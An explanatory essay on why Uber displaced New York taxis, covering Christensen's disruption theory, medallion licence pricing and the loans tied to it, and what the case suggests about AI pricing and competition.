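# Low-cost entrants and the Uber precedent: when a new business model displaces incumbents and when it does not

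## Taxis, Uber and the comparison with AI

Ride-hailing companies arrange car journeys through a smartphone app that finds a nearby driver, sets the fare and collects the payment. The largest is Uber, which Garrett Camp and Travis Kalanick founded in San Francisco in 2009. Its main American rival is Lyft. Within about ten years, the apps had taken three quarters of combined taxi and app rides in New York, and some taxi companies had gone bankrupt. Business writers have since treated this as the standard case of a low-cost newcomer (an entrant) beating established firms (the incumbents).

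Commentators on artificial intelligence now use the Uber case in two contradictory ways. Some cast the leading AI companies as Uber, selling cheaply at their investors' expense until they can charge more. Others cast them as the taxis, facing competition from cheaper AI models. Judging either comparison requires knowing why Uber won, which is disputed. Explanations include taxi licensing, a better way of matching drivers with riders, fares below cost, and the appeal of a large network.

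### The taxi trade before Uber

Before 2010, people in American cities could get a taxi by hailing one in the street, walking to a taxi stand, or phoning a dispatch company, which radioed a driver. *Taxi Services Regulation and Competition* (2007), a paper the United States government wrote for the OECD, also describes private contracts, which brought in 39% of taxi revenue in one survey.

Price competition between taxis hardly worked on the street. Haggling with each passing driver was more trouble than it was worth, and at a stand the cab at the front of the queue got the next customer whatever it charged. People who telephoned could in principle compare companies, but they probably cared more about a car arriving on time than about a slightly lower fare. In most large cities a public authority fixed the fare or set a maximum, and limited the number of cabs. Many authorities also set rules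 for the age of vehicles, drivers' knowledge of the streets and the maximum wait after a phone call. New York set its limit at 11,787 cabs in 1937 and added only about 900 in the decade before the OECD paper, so a medallion, the tradable licence to run a cab, could sell for more than $590,000.

Ninety-one per cent of the drivers were independent contractors, so Uber's later reliance on self-employed drivers was not new to the trade. Drivers without their own licence often paid a substantial fee to use someone else's. The American government judged that the industry in 2007 looked much as it had in 1984, and that computer dispatching was perhaps the biggest change ahead.

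### Uber from 2009 to 2026

Uber began as a premium service. In San Francisco in 2010, it let customers order a chauffeured black car for about one and a half times the price of a yellow cab, according to *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023). Wansley and Weinstein, law professors and critics of the company, argue that Uber later used low fares to drive rivals out. In July 2012, Uber added cheaper cars under the name UberX, still with commercially licensed drivers. Two smaller competitors, Sidecar and Lyft, took the decisive step of letting ordinary people carry passengers in their own cars. Uber first asked San Francisco's regulators to shut them down. When the city would not enforce its taxi rules, Uber copied its two competitors and opened UberX to private drivers in April 2013, at fares that were often well below a taxi's.

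By then Uber was already expanding. Its app reached New York in May 2011, Paris that December and London in the summer of 2012, and by the end of 2013 it operated in 65 cities. Investors paid for much of this. Wansley and Weinstein estimate that Uber raised around $24 billion before its stock market listing, and describe how it spent the money on discounts for riders and bonuses for drivers. Even with this funding, Uber withdrew from some markets. In August 2016, after losing about $2 billion in China, it sold its business there to a local ride-hailing company, DiDi, in return for a stake in it. In 2018 it left South-East Asia to another app, Grab, on similar terms. In both places its main competitor was another app with wealthy investors, not a taxi fleet under a licence cap.

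Uber went public in May 2019 at a valuation of $82 billion, while its operations were still losing billions of dollars a year. It had reported an annual profit for 2018, but that came from investments rather than from carrying passengers, according to Sherwood News' *Uber delivers its first annual profit since IPO’ing* (2024). City A.M.'s *Uber reports first ever full-year operating profit* gives the 2023 operating profit as $1.1 billion, compared with a loss of $1.8 billion the year before. By then, Uber had laid off staff, sold sidelines such as its self-driving car unit, and cut back discounts and driver bonuses.

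Uber's profits have lasted so far, though some analysts doubted in 2023 that they would. In the third quarter of 2026 the company made $1.4 billion from its operations on gross bookings (the full value of the rides, deliveries and freight it arranged) of $59.8 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), a summary of Uber's filing with the American stock market regulator. About 215 million people used the service each month and made 4.1 billion trips over the quarter, deliveries included. Delivery is now almost as large as the ride business, with the bookings of the two within $1 billion of each other, according to Szumski's *Uber Earnings* (2026), a note for the investment research firm Morningstar. Uber's current profits are therefore weak evidence that cheap rides alone ever paid back what investors spent on them. Uber also has newcomers to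 watch, such as Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and has increasingly entered American cities without Uber as a partner.

### New York, 2015 to 2020

The shift from taxis to ride-hailing apps is clearest in New York. The apps' share of combined taxi and app rides there rose from 12% in January 2015 to 76% in February 2020, the last full month before the pandemic, according to city taxi commission data cited by Wansley and Weinstein.

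Schneider (2016), in *Taxi, Uber, and Lyft Usage in New York City*, found that yellow taxis made 60,000 fewer trips a day in January 2016 than a year earlier, while Uber made 70,000 more. The similar figures suggest that many of the new Uber riders had switched from taxis, though totals cannot trace individual passengers. The city's licences limited the number of yellow taxis to just over 13,000, while the number of cars that worked for Uber in a month rose from 12,000 to 30,000 within about a year. The fleet sizes are not directly comparable, because an Uber car was counted if it made a single trip in the month, and many of the drivers worked only a few hours a week. The average yellow taxi was on the road 29 days a month and 14 hours a day.

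Market shares can also make a decline look steeper than it was. If the total number of rides doubles while the taxis' share drops from 88% to 24%, taxis provide 48 rides for every 88 they used to provide, a loss of a little under half. Schneider notes on a later page of charts that the commission publishes trip records largely as the companies submit them and does not guarantee their accuracy, but no plausible error would account for a change of this size.

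Dispatch companies had coexisted with street taxis for decades without such upheaval. The apps were different because they worked in both parts of the trade. Someone on a street corner could now order a car almost as easily as hail one, and could see when it would arrive. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body for transport policy, concluded in its work on Portugal that the apps had made the distinction between hailed and dispatched rides less clear, and that their popularity had reduced taxi operators' market share and income.

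### What a low price can mean

A fare can be low because the ride costs little to provide, or because somebody other than the passenger pays part of the cost. Telling these cases apart requires distinguishing fixed costs, which stay the same however much a firm sells, from marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit, such as one more ride.

Suppose a car costs $60 a day in lease and insurance, and each ride costs another $8 in fuel, wear and the driver's time. If the car makes ten trips a day, the lease and insurance add $6 to each ride, for a total of $14. At twenty trips, they add $3, for a total of $11. If two companies both charge $12, the one whose cars make twenty trips a day earns $1 a ride, while the one whose cars make ten loses $2 a ride, which its investors cover. Passengers pay both companies the same fare and cannot tell which one is losing money.

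The company with ten trips a day could still survive. Its $12 fare is more than the $8 that an extra ride costs, so each additional trip helps pay the lease, and at fifteen trips a day the company breaks even. A company charging $7 loses a dollar on each ride even before paying the lease, so growth increases its loss. Investors may fund either company for a while, but the first needs more customers and the second needs a higher fare or a lower cost per ride.

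### The two comparisons with AI

The same arithmetic applies to AI, with a few new terms. An AI model is the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, and a frontier AI company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, develops the most capable models. Training builds a model by using large numbers of chips to adjust its parameters (the numerical settings, also called weights, that determine its answers) to fit an enormous body of text and other data. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Companies usually charge for it by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model.

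Training a model is a fixed cost, since it is the same whether the model later answers one question or a billion. Inference is a marginal cost because each additional answer uses computing time and electricity. The distinction is less clear than it was with the car, because a company that wants to stay at the frontier must soon pay to train the next model too.

Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (March 2026) argues that AI companies, like Uber and Amazon before them, are attracting users with prices that cannot last. It expects them to charge more once they have gone public and their new shareholders want profits. May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, told Axios that they will raise prices "because they have to". The article counts cheap monthly subscriptions among the most heavily subsidised products, but it also reports that token prices have fallen partly because inference has become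 far more efficient. Some of the low price may therefore come from investors and some from real savings, and customers cannot tell how much comes from each, just as a passenger cannot with a $12 fare. This comparison concerns future prices, so it does not depend on AI companies destroying an equivalent of the taxi trade.

If the AI companies are the taxis, they sell the expensive product and others are undercutting them. *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*, an article in the technology newsletter Big Technology, reported that Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot all released competitive models at much lower prices within eight days in July 2026. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 cost less than half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and rivalled it on programming tests. Moonshot was about to release the weights of its Kimi K3, which would let other firms offer the model too, although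 its 2.8 trillion parameters make it expensive to run. Big Technology expected that there might eventually be six or more frontier developers instead of two or three, with much thinner margins on the models themselves.

The two comparisons lead to opposite forecasts. In the Uber version, prices rise and businesses that planned on cheap AI are in trouble, while in the taxi version, prices keep falling and the investors who financed the leading companies are in trouble. Both can be partly true at once, since a company can lose money on a product while a rival sells something similar for less. But they are hard to reconcile for long, because a company that plans to recover its early losses by raising prices needs its customers to have no cheaper alternative.

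Several questions about the taxi trade therefore need answers before anyone applies its lesson to AI. Could the incumbents respond, or did the law fix their fares and fleet sizes while the entrant changed both at will? Was the entrant's cost really lower, as with the car that makes twenty trips a day? If not, who paid for the low price, and what did they expect in return? Could customers leave when the price went up, as a rider with both Uber and Lyft on the same phone can do in seconds?

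## Entry from the bottom of the market: Christensen's theory and why Uber does not fit it

Business writers took the word "disruptive" from Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor who asked why well-run companies that listened to their customers and kept improving their products still lost their markets to small newcomers. He studied the computer disk drive makers of the 1970s and 1980s and set out an answer in a 1995 article and a 1997 book, *The Innovator's Dilemma*. In his theory, the newcomer enters at the bottom of the market with a product that most of the incumbents' customers would not want. Christensen did not think Uber had entered this way, although business writers routinely call it disruptive.

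### How an inferior product takes over a market

Established companies work mostly on sustaining innovations, improvements that their existing customers value, such as a clearer television picture or a fifth blade in a razor. The most demanding customers usually bring in the most profit, so companies design for them. In time the product becomes better than many customers need, which Christensen called overshooting, and some people still cannot afford it.

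A disruptive innovation begins with customers whom the incumbents neglect. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald distinguish two such starting points, or footholds, in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). An entrant with a low-end foothold sells a cheaper, merely adequate product to the incumbents' least demanding customers, while one with a new-market foothold sells to people who had not been buying such a product. In the late 1970s, for example, the makers of personal copiers sold to small organisations that could not afford Xerox's office machines and had made do with carbon paper.

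Most of the incumbents' customers do not switch at this stage, because they consider the new product worse and its low price does not make up for that. The entrant then improves the product until it is good enough for these customers, while keeping whatever made it cheap. Disruption, in Christensen's sense, has occurred once they switch in large numbers.

The incumbents could in principle stop this early on. Managers at established disk drive companies explained in interviews why they had not. Projects competed for money inside the firm, and improvements for large, familiar customers promised high margins, so firms usually funded those. Each decision made sense on its own, but together they left too little money for products for small markets with uncertain customers.

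Steel is Christensen's standard example of a low-end foothold. Traditional (integrated) mills make steel from iron ore in blast furnaces. Minimills melt scrap in electric furnaces, and at first they could make only low-grade products such as rebar, the rods that reinforce concrete. Rebar sold in smaller volumes and at lower margins than sheet steel, so the big producers had little reason to compete for it. Minimills later learned to make beams and sheet. By 2006 electric furnaces produced 57% of American raw steel, up from 45% in 1999, according to the Recycled Materials Association's *Mini-Mills on a Roll*.

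Nucor, which became the best-known minimill company, took decades to catch up with US Steel. In 1966 Nucor had revenue of $21 million and US Steel had $4.4 billion, according to Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*, an essay by Christensen's co-author Michael Raynor. Nucor reached $545 million by 1981, and by 2012 each company had a little over $19 billion.

Christensen and his co-authors use what they call a price umbrella to explain why Nucor and other minimills moved beyond rebar. Suppose a ton of rebar costs a traditional mill $300 to make and a minimill $250. As long as buyers need some of the traditional mills' output, the price has to stay near $300, and a minimill makes about $50 a ton. When the traditional mills give up rebar for more profitable products, the remaining minimills undercut one another until the price is close to $250. To get its margin back, a minimill must learn to make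 something the traditional mills still sell, such as beams, whose price still reflects those mills' higher costs. A low-cost entrant's early profits can therefore depend on higher-cost rivals staying in the market.

Netflix also began with customers who mattered little to the incumbent, Blockbuster, then the dominant American video rental chain. When Netflix started in 1997, its DVDs took several days to arrive by post. Most Blockbuster customers chose films on impulse, typically new releases, so Netflix instead attracted film enthusiasts who did not care about new releases, early owners of DVD players, and people who already shopped online. Streaming later removed the wait, and Netflix could then offer Blockbuster's main customers a wider choice at a low price. Blockbuster filed for bankruptcy protection in 2010. Christensen and colleagues argue that if Netflix had gone after Blockbuster's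 main customers from the beginning, Blockbuster would very likely have fought back hard, and might have won.

### Was Uber disruptive?

Uber went after the incumbents' main customers early, so Christensen, Raynor and McDonald denied that it was disruptive. A low-end foothold would have required taxis to be more plentiful, easier to use and cleaner than some passengers needed. A new-market foothold would have required Uber to start with people who did not take taxis. But it launched in San Francisco, which they considered well supplied with taxis, and its customers generally already hired rides. Few people thought the service worse than a taxi. Passengers could book with a few taps, pay without cash and rate the driver, usually at a competitive fare. Uber appealed to neglected customers only later, whereas disruptors usually start with them, so Christensen and his co-authors classed most of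 its strategy as sustaining innovation.

Christensen's theory does not easily explain Uber's success. It predicts that when an entrant offers the incumbents' own customers something better, the incumbents will improve their products and defeat it, or one of them will buy it. In Christensen's disk drive study, only 6% of the entrants that tried this succeeded. Success meant reaching $50 million in revenue, in 1987 dollars, in any single year from 1977 to 1989, so a company that later collapsed could still count as a success. Christensen and colleagues called Uber an outlier and attributed its success largely to taxi regulation, but admitted that they had no general way to account for such cases.

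They judged Uber differently when comparing it with limousines. UberSELECT, a service with more luxurious cars, usually cost less than a traditional limousine, but customers could not book it in advance. It therefore suited people at the low end of the limousine market, who would give up some convenience to save money. A company can thus be disruptive to one group of incumbents and not to another.

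In *Is Uber disruptive?* (2015), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argued that Christensen and his co-authors had overlooked safety. Taxi companies offered background checks and trained drivers, while UberX relied on passengers' ratings after the ride. Many people told Gans that they would not use UberX because they could not trust the drivers, so for them it was at first the inferior product. UberX also had an underserved market in young people, who found taxis expensive. In Gans's view, the taxi companies made the classic mistake of assuming that no newcomer could easily earn passengers' trust, and so they were slow to develop their own apps. His evidence comes mostly from conversations, including some with his teenage children, and shows only that some passengers saw UberX this way.

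Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, agreed with Christensen that Uber was not disruptive, but thought that "sustaining" badly understated what was happening to taxis. In *Beyond Disruption*, he noted that Uber had started with black cars, even further from the bottom of the market than Christensen allowed, and then worked its way down. He explained this by the cost of software. An app is expensive to build, and the cost per user is high while it has few users, so a company does well to begin with people who will pay a lot. Adding another user costs almost nothing, so the company can later lower its price and offer everyone the same good service. Thompson argued that an internet company therefore lacks the reason Christensen's incumbents had for leaving the low end to others, which was that serving it used up money and staff that earned more elsewhere.

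This fits the order of events better than Christensen's theory does, but it describes the app, not the ride. Each ride still has a marginal cost, like the $8 in the earlier example. Uber could lower its fares much further only if drivers accepted less money, drivers carried more passengers in the same hours, or investors paid the difference.

Much of the disagreement is about which product counts as Uber's starting point. Its black cars entered the market above taxis, and UberX with private drivers entered below them. Sidecar and Lyft used private drivers before Uber did, so Gans's description of a cheap service that many people did not yet trust fits those two companies better than it fits Uber. Schneider's New York figures are consistent with Christensen's view that Uber drew on existing taxi passengers, but they cannot show where in the market Uber started, because a disruptive entrant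 would also have reached those passengers by 2016.

### Do Christensen's own cases fit?

Uber's failure to pass Christensen's test matters less because most of his own examples do not pass it either. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked those examples in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2015. They questioned at least one expert on each of the 77 cases in Christensen's first two books on disruptive innovation, without mentioning the theory until the end of the interview. King's *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017) reports that 58% of the experts were academics, 18% were other authors of books on an industry's history, 14% had taken part in the industry and 10% were financial analysts. They judged each case on four parts of the theory.

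| Part of the theory | Cases that fitted, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements overshot what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents were capable of responding | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered because of the entrant | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

Overshooting had the least support. One expert, asked about surgery, wondered what it would look like there: "too little risk of death?" Only 17 incumbents had overshot, so at least 31 of the 48 that floundered had not. Christensen and his co-authors had ruled out a low-end foothold for Uber because taxis were not too good for their passengers, but by these experts' judgments the same objection would exclude most of the theory's own examples.

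In 30 cases the experts doubted that the incumbents could have responded at all. American law schools risked their accreditation if they taught too many hours online, and post office managers had little control over prices or working practices when email arrived. Christensen's theory is about companies that could respond but fail to. If taxi owners could not respond, their defeat belongs with these 30 cases.

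Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School, one of three authors who replied in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, objected that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. The small panel is a weakness for any single case, where a second expert might have disagreed with the first. It matters less for the total, because turning seven matches into a majority would take many errors in the same direction. Christensen had also chosen the cases to illustrate the theory, which should have favored it. The overshooting result is more open to challenge. An entrant whose first customers previously bought nothing does not obviously need incumbents to have overshot anyone's needs, so the survey may have wrongly counted some new-market cases as mismatches because they lacked this element.

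King and Baatartogtokh also looked for other explanations. In at least 40% of the cases, changed conditions had given large firms a greater cost advantage, leaving room for only a few winners, whether old or new. Railways gave large meatpackers this advantage because a plant near a major junction could now supply distant cities. In at least 30% of the cases, so many newcomers entered the market that some were likely to find the best business model before the smaller number of incumbents did, as happened with fast-food chains along the new American highways.

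The historian Jill Lepore had already attacked the theory in The New Yorker in 2014. According to Slate's (2014) summary, she re-examined Christensen's main examples and found that several supposed losers had survived. The disk drive maker Seagate, which Christensen presented as a victim of disruption, was still a leader in its industry. US Steel was still the largest American steel producer, and Lepore blamed its troubles more on labour problems than on minimills. She also called the theory circular, because its followers could explain any company's failure by saying that the company had not disrupted itself.

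Christensen replied that US Steel had survived only by retreating to sheet steel at the top of the market, and that disruption was "a process, not an event", as Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen* reported. Raynor added that the revenue of US Steel's steel business in 1986 was less than 40% of its level five years earlier, while Nucor had grown by almost half. Nucor rose from rebar to parity with the largest producer, much as the theory describes, but its rise does not show why US Steel shrank. King and Baatartogtokh point to the pensions and health care that steel companies had promised their workers while trade laws kept out foreign competition, and could not afford once the protection ended. The two explanations are compatible, because those promises raised the traditional mills' costs, and the minimills could earn more when their rivals' higher costs kept prices up.

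Raynor responded to the criticism that the theory is circular with an experiment. Business students and executives predicted which of a set of new businesses launched by Intel would succeed, and using the theory improved their accuracy by up to 50%. This shows that people can classify a company before they know whether it succeeds, though Raynor is one of the theory's main proponents and a test by someone else would be more convincing.

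Christensen's public forecasts went less well. He expected 1.8-inch disk drives to displace 2.5-inch ones, but manufacturers stopped making the smaller drives. In 2003 he and Raynor expected ultrasound to displace X-ray imaging, and it did not. He also expected the iPhone to fail, and later counted it as disruptive to laptops instead of to other phones. King cites this as an example of explaining away a failed prediction. The economist John Kay agreed with Lepore that Christensen and his followers had generalised too much from selected examples. Lepore's counterexamples were just as selective, according to Slate.

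### Why a capable incumbent may wait

Even incumbents with the means to respond often moved late. Christensen attributed this to the way companies choose their projects, but economists had an older explanation. A firm that already sells a profitable product gains less from a new one than a newcomer does, because the new product takes away some of its existing sales. Businesspeople call this cannibalisation. Economists call it the replacement effect and trace it to Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Suppose an incumbent earns $10 million a year from an old product, and a new product would earn $12 million but end sales of the old one:

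- The incumbent gains $12 million − $10 million = $2 million a year from launching it.
- An entrant gains $12 million − $0 = $12 million a year.

If development costs the equivalent of $5 million a year, only the entrant will go ahead. But if the incumbent expects the entrant to launch regardless, it expects to lose the $10 million whatever it does, so it has good reason to launch first. Economists call this preemption.

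Mitsuru Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, compared the strength of these motives using 1981–1998 data on makers of disk drives, the industry Christensen originally studied. Drives shrank over several generations. According to Igami's 2013 draft of the paper, only about half of the established makers ever adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

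Igami first estimated how readily buyers replaced old drives with new ones, and how companies' profits varied with the number of competitors. He then estimated the development costs that would best explain the companies' decisions, and simulated the industry again with companies that ignored one of the motives. He found that the incumbents had substantially lower development costs than the entrants, and strong reasons to act first. Cannibalisation still discouraged them from innovating, and could explain at least 57% of the gap in innovation between the two groups.

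Some of what earlier researchers took for inertia may therefore have been a reasonable decision to protect existing profits. The estimate depends on a model that assumes companies correctly anticipate how their industry will develop, which is generous to firms that later disappeared. Even so, an incumbent can recognize the threat from a low-cost rival and still delay its response, whether it sells disk drives or access to an AI model.

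### What the theory predicts about an entrant

In Raynor's version of Christensen's theory, an entrant is more likely to succeed if it first sells where the incumbents see little to gain, has a more efficient business model than theirs, and uses a technology that keeps improving. Its product can then get better without its costs rising to the incumbents' level. How quickly it catches up depends on the technology. Nucor needed more than 40 years to match the largest traditional steelmakers, while the personal computer maker Compaq took 12 to catch up with DEC, the leading maker of minicomputers.

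The theory gives little help in predicting which of several entrants with the same foothold will succeed. Many online retailers of the late 1990s followed a disruptive path, and only a few prospered. An entrant also cannot rely on incumbents to ignore it. In a teaching case that Christensen co-wrote, a start-up hoped that the large camera makers would overlook its camera, which was about as thin as a credit card, but one of them brought out a better product and drove the start-up from the market.

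The theory predicted that a company like Uber, which offered the incumbents' own customers a better service, would probably lose. Christensen and his co-authors had to look outside the theory, to the taxi laws, to explain why the taxi companies did not fight back effectively. They also said little about where Uber's low fares came from. A minimill could undercut a traditional mill and still make money because its steel cost less to produce. Uber's investors were paying for part of each cheap ride, so its low fares alone do not show that its rides cost less to provide.

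## Licences and fixed fares: why taxi owners could not respond, and who lost

A licence to run one yellow cab in New York sold for as much as $1.3 million in 2013. By October 2026 the price was around $100,000, according to *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (Nessen and Khalifeh, 2026). The laws that had made these licences valuable also kept their owners from competing with Uber. But Uber was only one cause of the collapse. Easy loans had already pushed the price well above what a cab's earnings could support, and much of the loss fell on drivers who had borrowed to buy late in the boom.

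### How a cap gives a licence its price

If anyone may run a taxi, unusually high earnings attract new cabs, which compete for the same passengers until each cab earns only enough to pay for the car, the fuel and the driver's time. A cap on licences keeps newcomers out, so each cab can go on earning more than these costs, and the licence owner receives the surplus each year. An owner who does not drive collects it by leasing the cab to someone who does, so a driver without a licence may earn no more than in another job.

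Where owners may sell their licences, a buyer pays in advance for the surplus to come. Economists say that the price capitalises the surplus. If the surplus stays the same every year:

price of the licence = expected yearly surplus ÷ required rate of return

The required rate of return is what the buyer could earn on another investment of similar risk. A buyer who expects $50,000 a year and wants 5% will pay $50,000 ÷ 0.05 = $1,000,000. A buyer who expects $10,000 and wants 8% will pay $10,000 ÷ 0.08 = $125,000. Most of the difference comes from the smaller surplus, since $10,000 a year at the old 5% would be worth only $200,000. The rest comes from the higher return that buyers want once the licence looks risky.

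Expected growth also raises the price of a licence. Buyers who expect the surplus to grow steadily subtract the growth rate from the return they require, so $30,000 a year growing at 2% is worth $30,000 ÷ (0.05 − 0.02), which is again $1,000,000. If they stop expecting growth, the price drops to $600,000, even if no cab has lost a passenger.

### From $2,500 to $1.3 million

New York had at least 16,900 taxis in the 1930s. The city's aldermen thought this was too many, because drivers earned little and cabs clogged the streets, so in 1937 they passed the Haas Act, which stopped the issue of new licences. The original limit was 13,595, according to the Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), which the city set up after the market collapsed. By the 1940s some owners had let their licences lapse, which left 11,787, the figure given in the American government's paper for the OECD. The city added no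 more until 1996, and auctioned 1,850 between then and 2014.

The act let owners sell their medallions, and the Task Force collected the prices. The auction prices below are for medallions reserved for individual owners. Companies usually paid more for theirs, which were sold in lots of two.

| Date | Price of one medallion |
|---|---|
| After the Second World War | $2,500 on average |
| 1961 | $21,000 to $23,000 |
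| 1985 | $100,000 |
| May 1996 auction | up to $177,000 |
| 2004 auctions | up to $360,000 |
| May 2008 auction | $524,000 |
| February 2014 auction | $863,742 on average |
| January 2018 | $188,796 on average |
| November 2019 | $164,518 on average |

City officials had reason to welcome rising medallion prices, because the city made more than $855 million from selling medallions and taxing their resale between 2002 and 2014. The city's taxi commission, which regulated the trade, also advertised medallions. Its brochure for the February 2014 auction showed a graph of past prices under the heading "It's Better than the Stock Market". In 2011 one of the commission's own analysts had concluded in an internal memo that medallions were selling for more than they were worth, and that a fall in prices could leave recent buyers with debts larger than their assets. The Task Force acknowledges that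 the commission's leaders may have had grounds to disagree, since some reports at the time supported the prices.

### The loans

Few drivers had several hundred thousand dollars, so they borrowed. Many lenders were credit unions, which are non-profit financial cooperatives. Interest was low, at about 3% to 4% a year, and the monthly payments looked affordable because lenders calculated them as if the borrower had 25 or 30 years to repay. But the rest of the loan fell due after only three or four years.

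On a $700,000 loan at 4%, with payments calculated over 30 years but the balance due after three, an owner would pay about $3,340 a month. After three years, the owner would have paid about $120,000, about two thirds of it interest, and would still owe about $661,000. While medallion prices were rising, the lender replaced the old loan with a new one when it came due. Some owners borrowed more than they owed and spent the difference on other things, so even people who had bought early could end up with large debts. Other loans required only interest payments, so the debt never shrank.

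This worked only as long as the medallion could secure the next loan. If its price fell to $300,000, no lender had reason to lend $661,000 against it, and selling it would not clear the owner's debt. Federal inspectors later found that three credit unions had often based loans on inflated medallion prices when they should have checked whether the cab would earn enough to repay them.

Mohammed Hoque, a driver who made about $30,000 in 2014, signed a contract that year requiring him to pay $1.7 million, more than fifty years of that income. He worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, and still fell behind. Brian Rosenthal, who investigated his case for the New York Times, traced much of the damage to a small group of industry leaders. He reported that they had artificially driven up licence prices and steered thousands of drivers into reckless loans.

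### The collapse and the relief programme

By October 2014 the average price of an individual medallion had fallen 17% from its spring 2013 peak, to $872,000. The taxi commission had published figures showing flat prices, and it removed them from its website after the New York Times asked about them, according to a Times report reprinted in VI Consortium's *As Uber Continues To See Rapid Growth, Taxi Medallion Price Plummets* (2014). CBS News' *How much is a NYC taxi medallion worth these days?* reported that one medallion sold for $241,000 in March 2017.

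The three credit unions held about $1 billion of medallion loans when they failed, and their failures cost the federal fund that insures credit union deposits an estimated $765.5 million. Foreclosures accounted for two thirds of the medallions that changed hands in 2019. In a city survey of about 450 owner-drivers, the median debt was $499,000, roughly three times the price of a medallion at the time, and the median monthly payment was $2,600. More than 950 owners had filed for bankruptcy. At least nine people in the city's taxi and hire-car trades took their own lives within two years, and reports suggested that money troubles played some part.

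In January 2020 the Task Force recommended that the city and its partners buy drivers' loans and reduce the amount owed. The city later set up a Medallion Relief Program and an expanded version, MRP+, but owners could get relief only if their lender agreed to forgive part of the loan. Harvir Singh, a driver who had bought a medallion with his father for about $220,000 in 2019, could not get relief because their lender and the city disagreed over the terms. When their loan fell due in 2024, they had to refinance it at 9%, up from 5% (AutoMarketplace, 2025, *The Real Economics of an NYC Taxi Medallion in 2025*).

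Prices have stayed low since. In February 2025 the head of the taxi commission told the city council that medallions were selling for between $90,000 and $200,000 (citymeetings.nyc, *Current medallion values and TLC's role in the market*, 2025). Sales rose from 777 in 2023 to 1,003 in 2024. The trade newsletter AutoMarketplace, in *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%* (2025), reported a price of $115,000 in October 2025, up from $90,000 a year earlier. The $100,000 reported a year later suggests the recovery did not last.

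The cap on yellow cabs may no longer limit their number. *Uber Opens NYC Driver Waitlist as FHV Trips Rise* (AutoMarketplace, 2025) reports that owners had 2,971 medallions in storage in late 2025, although yellow-cab trips were up 15.5% on the year before. If unused medallions are easy to find, scarcity alone should not make one worth $100,000. Some medallions may be in storage because their owners cannot pay for a car, but part of today's price probably reflects hope that the trade will recover.

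### How much of the fall was Uber's doing

The price of a medallion rose from $200,000 in 2002 to more than $1 million in 2014, while drivers' incomes barely changed, according to Quartz's *Who's to blame for the plight of the taxi driver*. In CBS News' *With pandemic, NYC taxi drivers' livelihoods hang in the balance*, Rosenthal said that the revenue a medallion had to bring in did not change at all. Cheaper borrowing can explain some of the increase, but halving the return that buyers require only doubles the price, and the price rose more than fivefold. Buyers must also have expected earnings to grow, or expected to resell at a higher price.

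The timing also points to the loans as a cause. Average prices for individual medallions peaked in the spring of 2013, when the apps still had few of the city's riders, and in early 2015 the apps' share of taxi and app rides was only 12%. But this does not rule out Uber as a cause, because a medallion's price depends on future earnings and investors could see the apps coming. Prices were also falling in other large American cities by late 2014, which New York's auctions and advertising cannot explain.

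Uber then took a large part of the business. Yellow cabs made 485,000 trips a day in 2014 and about 296,000 in early 2018, a drop of 39%. Revenue per cab had fallen much less, by about 10% since 2011, according to Quartz. Part of the difference may come from a fare rise in 2012 and from idle cabs, which reduce total trips but not the average revenue of the cabs still working.

A 10% fall in revenue can reduce the price of a licence by much more than 10%. Suppose a cab takes $150,000 a year in fares, and the car, the fuel and the drivers' pay cost $110,000. The surplus is $40,000, so at a 5% return the licence is worth $800,000. If fare revenue falls by 10% and costs do not change, the surplus drops to $25,000 and the licence is worth $500,000, which is 37.5% less.

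The blame can be divided roughly between the boom and Uber by comparing medallion prices with their 2002 level, before most of the boom. The fall from $1 million to $200,000 reversed the boom, and a further drop of about $100,000 took the price below its 2002 level. That further drop is larger after inflation, and without Uber the price might never have fallen back to its 2002 level. Still, the comparison suggests that Uber alone would not have caused losses on this scale. Jon Gray, president of the investment company Blackstone, has used the medallion's collapse to warn of what AI could do to businesses that look safe, AutoMarketplace reported. The analogy works best for businesses that have also borrowed heavily on the assumption that nothing will change.

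Sellers, brokers and the city had already been paid when medallion prices fell. Buyers' losses depended heavily on when they bought. Someone who paid $100,000 in 1985 and never borrowed against the medallion could still sell it for about that much in 2026, after four decades of income. Someone who paid the average price at the February 2014 auction lost more than $750,000.

### Why taxi owners could not answer

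Taxi owners could not change their fares to compete because the city set the meter rate. A cab could not charge less on a slow afternoon, or more on a busy night to bring out extra drivers. Owners also could not easily pass on higher costs. New York has raised yellow-cab fares once in 14 years, in 2022, and drivers' operating costs have since risen by about 16%, according to *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* (Khalifeh, 2026). App drivers have done better from regulation. The city introduced minimum pay rates for them in 2019 and has raised the rates six times for inflation, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *License Pause Report* (2026).

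Owners could not add cabs when demand rose, because only the city could issue a medallion. They could not take bookings either. Yellow cabs had used radio dispatch since the 1960s, and drivers often refused people who hailed them in the street. By 1987 the city had made them remove the radios and restricted them to street hails. Yellow cabs had therefore once offered Uber's most popular feature, ordering a car by phone, until the city banned them from doing so. The city later allowed apps for hailing taxis and ran a trial that let them quote a fare in advance, but by early 2020 few taxi apps were doing this.

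Ownership was also fragmented. The law reserved 42% of medallions for individual owners, and until 2016 those who had bought after January 1990 had to drive the cab themselves for part of the year. An owner with one cab could not afford to develop an app, and an app with one cab would have been useless to passengers. Thousands of owners would have had to agree on a system and share the cost.

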